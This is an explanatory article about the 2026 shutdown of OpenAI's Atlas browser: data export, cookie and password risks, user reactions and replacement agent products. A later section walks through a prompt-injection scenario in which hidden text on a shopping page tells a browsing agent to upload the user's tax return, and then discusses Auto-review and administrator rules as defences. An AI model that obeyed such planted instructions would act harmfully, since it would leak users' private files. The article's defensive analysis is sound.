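Bookmarks were the easiest to save because Chrome and other browsers can import the HTML file. Many users also had older copies of their bookmarks and passwords in their previous browser, since importing them into Atlas had left the originals in place. They risked losing only what they had added or changed since.

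Browsing history was harder to save because OpenAI described no way to export it. The company suggested bookmarking important pages, which is hardly practical for nine months of browsing. On its help page, OpenAI wrote in one place that history "may not" transfer automatically and in another that it "will not." It used both wordings for bookmarks and open tabs too. A user who saw only "may not" could have decided to wait and see whether their data transferred.

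### Cookies and signed-in sessions

The instructions on cookies were the most confusing because they left it unclear what users could do with an exported cookie file. OpenAI promised that Atlas would provide export options "where available", but wrote further down the page that users could not import cookies or active sessions into another browser. Elsewhere, it suggested that Chrome might accept cookies through "a supported import path".

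According to the July 9 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, customers could export cookies and passwords to the ChatGPT desktop app, and bookmarks to Chrome. The desktop app has a built-in browser, so by "another browser" OpenAI may have meant one from another maker.

Cookies can be moved between browsers. Atlas added a way to import them from Chrome in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes*. After the cutoff, however, OpenAI told people to sign in to their websites again.

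Exported cookies need as much protection as passwords. Once a website has checked someone's password, and perhaps a code from their phone, it gives the browser a cookie as proof. The browser sends that cookie with each later request, and the website lets the user in without asking for the password again. A thief who loads the cookie into a different browser can often get in the same way. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT Atlas ends on August 9* (2026) warned that whoever holds the files can pose as the user.

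A stolen session can be worse than a stolen password because the thief may not need the login code from the user's phone. Sessions expire, and users can often end them by signing out, but a file containing all of a browser's cookies could still give a thief access to dozens of accounts at once.

Before the cutoff, OpenAI told users not to share cookie or session files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access they were giving. After the cutoff, it told them not to share the files with anyone. The later advice is better, because users don't need to give anyone these files to change browsers, and a scammer offering to help might ask for them.

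### Saved passwords

Atlas had a full password manager, but the help page from before the cutoff had no instructions for saving passwords. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI to shut down 'ChatGPT Atlas' browser* (2026) warned that passwords would not move automatically. The release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers mentioned the export to the desktop app, but few home users would have read them.

Two guides from the last week, one from Notebookcheck and the other TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* (2026), gave much the same information as the help page and did not explain how to save passwords either. OpenAI may have explained it in its emails or in Atlas.

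OpenAI finally addressed passwords on the rewritten page, where it explained how to use an exported CSV file. A CSV file is a plain table, so anyone who opens it can read the passwords, and OpenAI told users to delete it after importing them elsewhere. The instructions came too late for people who had not exported their passwords, and OpenAI referred them to each website's account recovery process.

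According to OpenAI's *Setting up the Atlas browser*, Atlas also supported passkeys, which let people sign in with a key secured by their device instead of a password. OpenAI's instructions for leaving Atlas don't mention passkeys. Users who relied on a passkey saved in Atlas may have had to sign in another way and create a new one.

### Browser memories and conversations

OpenAI did not mention browser memories on its earlier help page. These were separate from ChatGPT's own memories, so they probably did not carry over to ChatGPT. Losing them was likely a small inconvenience for most people.

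Deleting Atlas's memories was a more serious problem, because users had to delete their browsing history in Atlas to do it, and they could no longer get into the app. OpenAI warned them not to assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings would delete the data, and directed them to its Privacy Portal or support staff. It gave no date for deleting the remaining memories itself. Undeleted memories could matter much more than a lost bookmark if they included a medical matter, as they did in Lena Cohen's test.

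ChatGPT conversations needed no rescue. Subscriptions continued too, so anyone who had been paying mainly for agent mode had to cancel separately.

### Why OpenAI could not leave Atlas running

A browser becomes less safe after its maker stops updating it, because it runs code from every website its user visits and people keep finding flaws that let malicious code do more than it should. In Atlas, an attacker who exploited such a flaw might have reached saved passwords and signed-in accounts.

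Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) noted that Atlas was a fork of Chromium. OpenAI maintained its own modified copy of the code, so Chromium's security fixes reached Atlas users only after OpenAI had added them to that copy and released an update. Because Chromium's code is public, attackers can study a fix to learn how the flaw worked, then look for browsers that still have it. An abandoned fork therefore becomes more dangerous as Chromium publishes more fixes.

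OpenAI cited the need for security fixes when it told people to leave Atlas. Its help page included a question about whether the browser would keep getting updates, but the answer neither promised nor ruled them out before the August 9 shutdown. People who stayed until the last day may have been using a browser with known flaws.

Security is a strong reason not to let people browse in Atlas indefinitely, but a much weaker reason not to let them open the app to retrieve their own data. *Feature Request* asked for a small update that would keep the internet connection off but let users export bookmarks, passwords and the addresses of their open tabs. This update would avoid most of the danger because it would not load web pages. OpenAI would have had to build and test it, but that seems like modest work compared with maintaining a browser. The forum automatically closed the thread after 24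 hours, with no replies.

### Instructions for workplaces

OpenAI asked workplace administrators to check whether their members used Atlas and to pass on the shutdown date and export instructions. Administrators also had to make sure the replacements were available in their workspace, update internal documents that mentioned Atlas, and remind people to treat session files as sensitive.

Atlas users could be hard to find, especially at companies on the Business plan, where the browser was on by default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas did not send activity records to businesses' audit and security monitoring systems. Administrators therefore had to search company Macs with device-management software or ask people directly.

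Businesses had less to save if they had followed OpenAI's advice to keep sensitive data out of Atlas and test it with a small group and no real work logins. They could also use device-management software to turn off Atlas's password manager, which would have left fewer passwords to move.

TechRepublic recommended that, before removing Atlas, someone responsible for each workflow sign in to the replacement, check that earlier conversations and files were there, and complete a typical task. It also advised IT teams to record login failures and permission changes, and to limit the agent to the accounts each task requires. The advice was sensible, but TechRepublic published it on a Thursday and Atlas was due to stop working that Sunday, which left very little time to follow it.

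The new desktop app also needed updates. On August 6, OpenAI began letting administrators turn off the app's automatic updates so they could review new versions first. Administrators who did so became responsible for installing security fixes promptly, and OpenAI offered no extended support for old versions.

### How users reacted

Readers of MacRumors mostly made fun of Atlas. The reader who wrote the top-rated comment, with a score of 22, hoped the closure would start a collapse of AI. Another replied to OpenAI's question about chatting with a web browser, "even if I could, I wouldn't". One reader, whose comment had a score of 10, defended dropping Atlas and Sora as very smart business. These readers may never have used Atlas, so their comments are better evidence of attitudes toward OpenAI than of what Atlas users lost.

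People waiting for the promised Windows and phone versions had no data to save, but OpenAI's failure to release those versions also drew complaints, including one sent to Sun on X. tbreak's *ChatGPT Atlas Is Dead* told readers to stop waiting for the Windows version because OpenAI had cancelled it.

In *Please let us keep using Atlas*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user said they had made Atlas their default browser because they trusted OpenAI, and asked the company to keep it in "maintenance mode" for existing users. A supporter added the hashtag #SaveAtlas. Granting the request would still require work from OpenAI, since even a browser with no new features needs security fixes.

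Their main practical complaint was that OpenAI's replacements were designed for giving tasks to an agent. In *Please preserve regular Chat with live webpage context after Atlas*, a user wanted to browse by hand and discuss the open page in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, as Atlas's sidebar allowed. The user tested the desktop app and the Chrome extension and found that ChatGPT could read the page only in a Work or Codex session. Support staff passed on the feedback but couldn't say whether OpenAI planned to change this.

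Around the time of the cutoff, the same user said the desktop app now worked as they had hoped and thanked OpenAI. They later retracted the claim after more testing showed that ordinary chat could access the page's address but not its contents.

Deriz_Syarief raised a related problem in *Please preserve Atlas' Project workflow in the ChatGPT Chrome Extension*. Atlas let people discuss a web page inside a ChatGPT Project, which kept related conversations and files together, but the extension started a separate task each time. Someone signing as "Mark G." acknowledged the gap in a reply and said the request would go to the team.

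A commenter in *Atlas → ChatGPT Desktop* argued that for people who worked in Atlas every day, "these details are the product". The forum posts describe specific losses in convincing detail, but they don't show how many users had the same losses. The same person appears to have posted in at least three of these threads.

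## Where the functions of Atlas went

Three products had taken over Atlas's browsing. The new ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser, ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser on OpenAI's servers, and an extension lets ChatGPT work in the user's own Chrome browser. Forum users who wanted Atlas's sidebar back were comparing it with these products. In Atlas, the user and the agent shared one browser and one set of accounts. With the new products, the choice of browser determines which accounts ChatGPT can use and whether the user's computer has to stay on.

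ChatGPT Work is the agent that does most of this browsing. It splits a goal into steps and produces finished material such as a spreadsheet or slides. It can run tasks on a schedule, and plugins connect it to services like Slack and Google Drive. In the desktop app, it sits between Chat, for ordinary conversation, and Codex, for programming. Long tasks use more of a plan's allowance than short ones.

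This is how the three browsers compared in late 2026:

| | Built-in browser | Cloud browser | Chrome extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In the desktop app, on the user's computer | On OpenAI's servers | In the user's own browser |
| Accounts ChatGPT can use | Those the user signed in to inside the app | Those the user signed in to through the cloud browser | Those the user is already signed in to |
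| How the user can watch | Sees the same page as ChatGPT | Follows progress in the conversation or opens the live browser | Sees the agent's tabs in a group of their own |
| Systems | macOS, Windows, Linux (preview) | Web and mobile | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi |
| Plans | All, including Free | Paid plans except Go | No plan requirement in OpenAI's setup guide, though availability varies |
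| A task it suits | Reviewing a website while building it | Finding an appointment at a motor vehicle office | Filing expenses in a company system |

### The built-in browser

OpenAI first offered this browser in the Codex app in April 2026 and carried it over to the new ChatGPT app in July, according to Hall's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. Windows users, who never got Atlas, could use it from the first day.

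The user opens the browser from a Work or Codex session, and ChatGPT can then move between tabs and download files. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser also supports extensions, saved passwords and automatic form filling. In annotation mode, the user can select part of a page and leave a comment for ChatGPT, such as a request to make a heading smaller.

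The built-in browser keeps its own cookies and history, so it does not have access to the accounts a person uses in Chrome. Users can sign in to a few shops there without signing in to their bank or email, which gives them some of the protection of Atlas's logged-out mode. The app also lets people import cookies from another browser, which weakens this separation.

Since the end of August, ChatGPT has also been able to use "site tools" in this browser. These are functions that a website offers directly to AI agents through a proposed web standard called WebMCP. A shop could offer a tool that searches its catalog, so the agent would not have to find the search box on the page. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, each tool works only while the page that provides it is open, and users can turn the feature off. The feature's usefulness depends on how many websites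 adopt the standard.

OpenAI doesn't seem to expect people to do all their browsing in the app. In its guide, it suggests opening a link outside the app to continue in one's "regular browser".

### The cloud browser

The cloud browser runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's data centers, so a person can start a task on their phone, switch the phone off and look at the result later. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT, rather than the user, chooses when to use this browser, and may use a plugin instead if that can do the job directly.

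At first, the cloud browser was of little use for anything that involved an account. In July, an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that a task would stop if a website required the user to sign in. OpenAI changed this on August 25, and signing in now works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the request, and the address that will receive the password, for signs of phishing.
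3. The user enters the password in a secure form, which sends it directly to the remote browser. The model doing the task cannot see it.
4. ChatGPT continues in the signed-in session. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

OpenAI does not store the password, but it keeps the cookies that let ChatGPT return to the account, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The cloud browser therefore keeps signed-in sessions on OpenAI's servers, whereas Atlas kept them on the user's Mac. Privacy Guides quoted a promise from OpenAI's website that in Atlas, "all automation happens locally in your browser", although Atlas still sent page content to OpenAI so that ChatGPT could read it.

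Websites can also block the cloud browser, even when the same page opens normally on the user's computer. OpenAI publishes instructions for site owners who want to allow it, so sites can evidently recognize it. Atlas was harder to block because it looked like Chrome to websites.

If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the remote browser from a phone or computer. It also asks for confirmation before bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. The user still has to complete the last step of some transactions.

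### The Chrome extension

The extension is the closest replacement for Atlas's agent mode, because it lets ChatGPT work in a browser where the user is already signed in. It began as an add-on for Codex. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommended it for websites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce, a system companies use to keep track of customers. The agent opens its own group of tabs, so the user can keep browsing in the others.

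The "Side Chat" panel in ChatGPT's Chrome extension does much the same job as the Atlas sidebar. On July 30, OpenAI updated the extension so that users can refer to other open tabs, ask about a highlighted passage or a YouTube video, and open the panel by right-clicking on a page, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Chrome extension can now read your tabs* (2026).

The extension requests broad permissions when the user installs it, which can include reading and changing data on every website, reading browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices, and managing downloads. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses each new website, but OpenAI's own software sets that limit, and Chrome has already given the extension much wider access.

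Access to browsing history is more restricted. ChatGPT must ask every time before consulting it, and users can't give permanent permission. OpenAI says it keeps no separate, complete record of what the extension does in Chrome, but it stores any page text and screenshots that become part of a conversation.

Safari is not supported, which matters to former Atlas users because all of them had Macs. They can instead press both Command keys to send ChatGPT an "Appshot", a screenshot of the front window along with any text the program makes available. This is enough for a question about a page, but ChatGPT can't click on anything in a screenshot.

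### One price comparison in four browsers

Suppose someone wants to compare the price of a vacuum cleaner at four online shops and enter the results in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's documentation suggests this would work differently in each browser.

In Atlas, the user would have started agent mode and named the product and the shops. The agent worked in the user's signed-in session, so it could see any member discounts. It could then have typed the prices into an online spreadsheet such as Google Sheets. The agent could not open an Excel file on the Mac, so the user would have had to copy the prices into it.

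With the built-in browser, ChatGPT opens the shops in tabs while the user watches. By default, it asks for permission at each new site. It can then put the prices in the Excel file. Member discounts appear only if the user has also signed in to the shops inside the app.

With the cloud browser, the user can send the request from a phone and do something else while it runs. ChatGPT can create a spreadsheet or update one in Google Drive through a plugin, but the cloud browser cannot access files on the user's computer. One of the shops may block the cloud browser, and a shop that sets prices by location could show it a different price from the user's. The cloud browser has an advantage when the job needs repeating, because ChatGPT Work can check websites every morning and report what has changed.

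A user who already has all four shops open in Chrome can use the extension to refer to those tabs in Side Chat, ask for a comparison, and have ChatGPT fill in a Google Sheets page in another tab. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* (2026) describes trying the tab feature on a cluttered browser and calls the result "genuinely useful".

The extension seems easiest for a single comparison because it needs no new logins and can read the prices the user would see. It also works much as Atlas did, without requiring a change of browser.

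### What OpenAI kept, changed and dropped

OpenAI did not promise to reproduce all of Atlas. By BGR's account, Sun's posts on the day of the announcement presented the updated extension as a way to bring some of its best features to other browsers. The result by late 2026 was mixed:

| Atlas function | Outcome | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sidebar | Changed | Side Chat in Chrome, Edge, Brave and Vivaldi |
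| Agent mode | Changed | ChatGPT Work and Codex, using any of the three browsers |
| Browser memories | Changed | Computer History, for some paying Mac users |
| Search page | Dropped | No direct replacement; ChatGPT can still search the web |
| Tab tools | Changed | Several tabs in the built-in browser; the extension can tidy the user's own |
| Profiles | Dropped | Chrome's own profiles, each with its own copy of the extension |
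| Saved passwords | Kept | Password manager in the built-in browser |
| Parental controls | Unclear | OpenAI's guides to the three browsers do not mention them |

The sidebar counts as changed because it connects differently to the rest of ChatGPT. In the summer, a forum user found that only Work and Codex sessions could read an open page. The same user later reported in *Please preserve regular Chat with live webpage context after Atlas* that ordinary conversations in the desktop app could also read one, but withdrew the claim after more tests. OpenAI has since said the extension can access the user's full conversation history, which may have fixed part of the problem.

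Computer History is the feature closest to Atlas's browser memories. It lets ChatGPT look up earlier activity when someone asks, for instance, for the planning document they had open yesterday. OpenAI does not appear to have presented it as a replacement. Atlas summarized the content of web pages, while Computer History records what the user does in selected websites and other apps. It does not take screenshots or record sound, and it leaves out private browsing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

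Computer History is also harder to get than browser memories, which were available to anyone with Atlas, including people on the Free plan. It is off by default and limited to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers with Macs. Users who have access can choose which apps and sites it covers, and can inspect or delete individual entries. This is an improvement on Atlas, where deleting a memory meant deleting the browsing history behind it.

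The search page was probably the least useful part to move, because it was useful only in a browser that people opened first. The built-in browser suggests addresses as the user types, but OpenAI no longer has its own start page in people's main browser. Having one had been a large part of the commercial case for Atlas.

Parents have the most reason to check what carried over. In Atlas, they could turn off agent mode and browser memories for a child's account. The desktop app is available on the Free plan and gives its agent more access than Atlas did, but these guides don't mention parental controls.

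### What the new agent can reach

Atlas's agent could work only inside the browser. In the new desktop app, ChatGPT can also work with the rest of the computer, mainly through Computer Use.

| Action | Agent in Atlas | ChatGPT in the new desktop app |
|---|---|---|
| Download files | No | Yes, and it may ask before saving one |
| Use files on the computer | No | Yes, with permission |
| Operate other programs | No | Yes, in programs the user allows on macOS and Windows |
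| Use passwords saved in the browser | No | Not specified in OpenAI's guide |
| Look up past browsing | Yes, through browser memories if they were on | Yes, through the Chrome extension, with a new request each time |

The wider access makes ChatGPT more useful for office work, where much of the material is in files. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of finding over-budget categories in a spreadsheet in Apple's Numbers app. Atlas's agent could have done this only with an online copy.

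OpenAI kept some limits on the agent. According to *Computer Use*, an OpenAI guide from before the merger, the agent could not control Codex itself or a terminal, the window for typing commands to the computer. Controlling either one could let it get around its security rules. It also could not sign in as the computer's administrator or approve security prompts.

Hidden instructions are more dangerous when an agent has this much access. In the vacuum cleaner example, one of the shop pages could contain text telling the agent to find last year's tax return on the computer and upload it to another website. The agent in Atlas could have been fooled by this text, but it could not have opened the file. The new agent may be able to open the file and upload it.

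To succeed, the attack must still fool the model, and with the default settings the user must approve the unfamiliar website. The Chrome extension can upload files from the computer only after the user changes a setting in Chrome, and OpenAI says ChatGPT always asks before uploading one. But users who have just approved several harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

Companies have an additional problem because their employees' agents can act in live business systems. OpenAI warned that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's own. A month before the merged app came out, eWEEK's *OpenAI Codex Superapp Raises Enterprise Security Questions* (2026) argued that the new abilities made Codex more useful to businesses but harder for their IT and security teams to handle.

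### Auto-review and administrator rules

Part of OpenAI's answer is Auto-review, in which another AI model checks an important action before the agent carries it out. At launch, OpenAI said Auto-review would check actions involving connected tools and help prevent unauthorized sharing of sensitive information. By November, it could also check some browser actions, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*.

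In the tax return example, the reviewing model could detect that uploading a private file has nothing to do with comparing vacuum cleaners. It doesn't tire of requests as people do, and if it handles the routine ones, users have fewer to read. But it is a language model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. OpenAI's guide covers only "eligible" browser actions, which it doesn't list, and gives no figures for how many harmful actions Auto-review catches.

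Rules set by workplace administrators are more dependable because they don't rely on a model's judgment. An administrator can block every website by default and allow a few. Separate rules control uploads, downloads and which desktop programs the agent may use. Employees cannot override a block by approving a request. Administrators can also make approvals expire after the agent's current turn or at the end of the conversation.

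A company could therefore limit the price comparison to the four shops and Google Sheets, and forbid uploads to any of them. Hidden text on a shop page could then not make the agent upload the tax return to the attacker's website. It might still make the agent paste private information into a form on an allowed site, so the rules reduce the possible damage but don't eliminate it. This is close to what David C of the NCSC recommended.

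Administrators can also make mistakes with these rules. More than one policy can apply to the same employee, and a policy set to "Stops after match" makes the software skip everything below it, including the company's general restrictions. An exception for one team could therefore remove protections that the administrator thought were still in force. OpenAI lets administrators preview a policy for a particular user before saving it, which could help them catch such mistakes.

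These detailed rules came after the agent. OpenAI turned ChatGPT Work on by default for Enterprise and Edu customers on July 23, unless an administrator had opted out, and announced the new browser and computer controls on September 3. In the six weeks between, administrators had only coarser settings.

People using ChatGPT at home can allow or block individual websites, though no company sets rules for them. In the cloud browser, they can review every request themselves or have ChatGPT check each new address and ask only about those that look unsafe. They can also allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

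### Changes after July

The replacements were less complete when Atlas closed than they were by the end of the year:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July 9 | OpenAI releases the new desktop app for macOS and Windows and introduces ChatGPT Work |
| July 30 | Side Chat can use several open tabs and highlighted text |
| August 9 | Date set for Atlas to stop working |
| August 14 | Linux version of the desktop app, as a preview |
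| August 25 | Plus and Pro users can sign in to websites in the cloud browser |
| August 31 | Site tools; extension available for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi |
| September 3 | Detailed browser and computer rules for administrators |
| September 29 | "Dots", agents that keep working between conversations |

Atlas users who moved on time had to wait 16 days after the cutoff before the cloud browser could sign in to a website, and 22 days before the extension officially worked in a browser other than Chrome. OpenAI could have avoided some of this wait by closing Atlas in September. Given these dates, neither change is likely to have contributed much to August's jump in OpenAI's agentic traffic.

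Dots go further than the cloud browser, because each has its own cloud computer and can pursue a goal for days within limits the user sets. An agent that works for that long depends even more on automatic checks, because the user is seldom there to notice a mistake. At launch, OpenAI offered dots to some Pro and Business Premium customers, but not to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

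Of the products that took over Atlas's functions and have published user figures, the extension has reached the most people. In early December, the Chrome Web Store page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* extension listed 11 million users. That number probably includes many people who installed the extension but rarely open it. Even so, it supports Sun's argument that OpenAI could reach people more easily in the browser they already had. The extension's average rating was 3.4 out of 5, from about 1,300 ratings.
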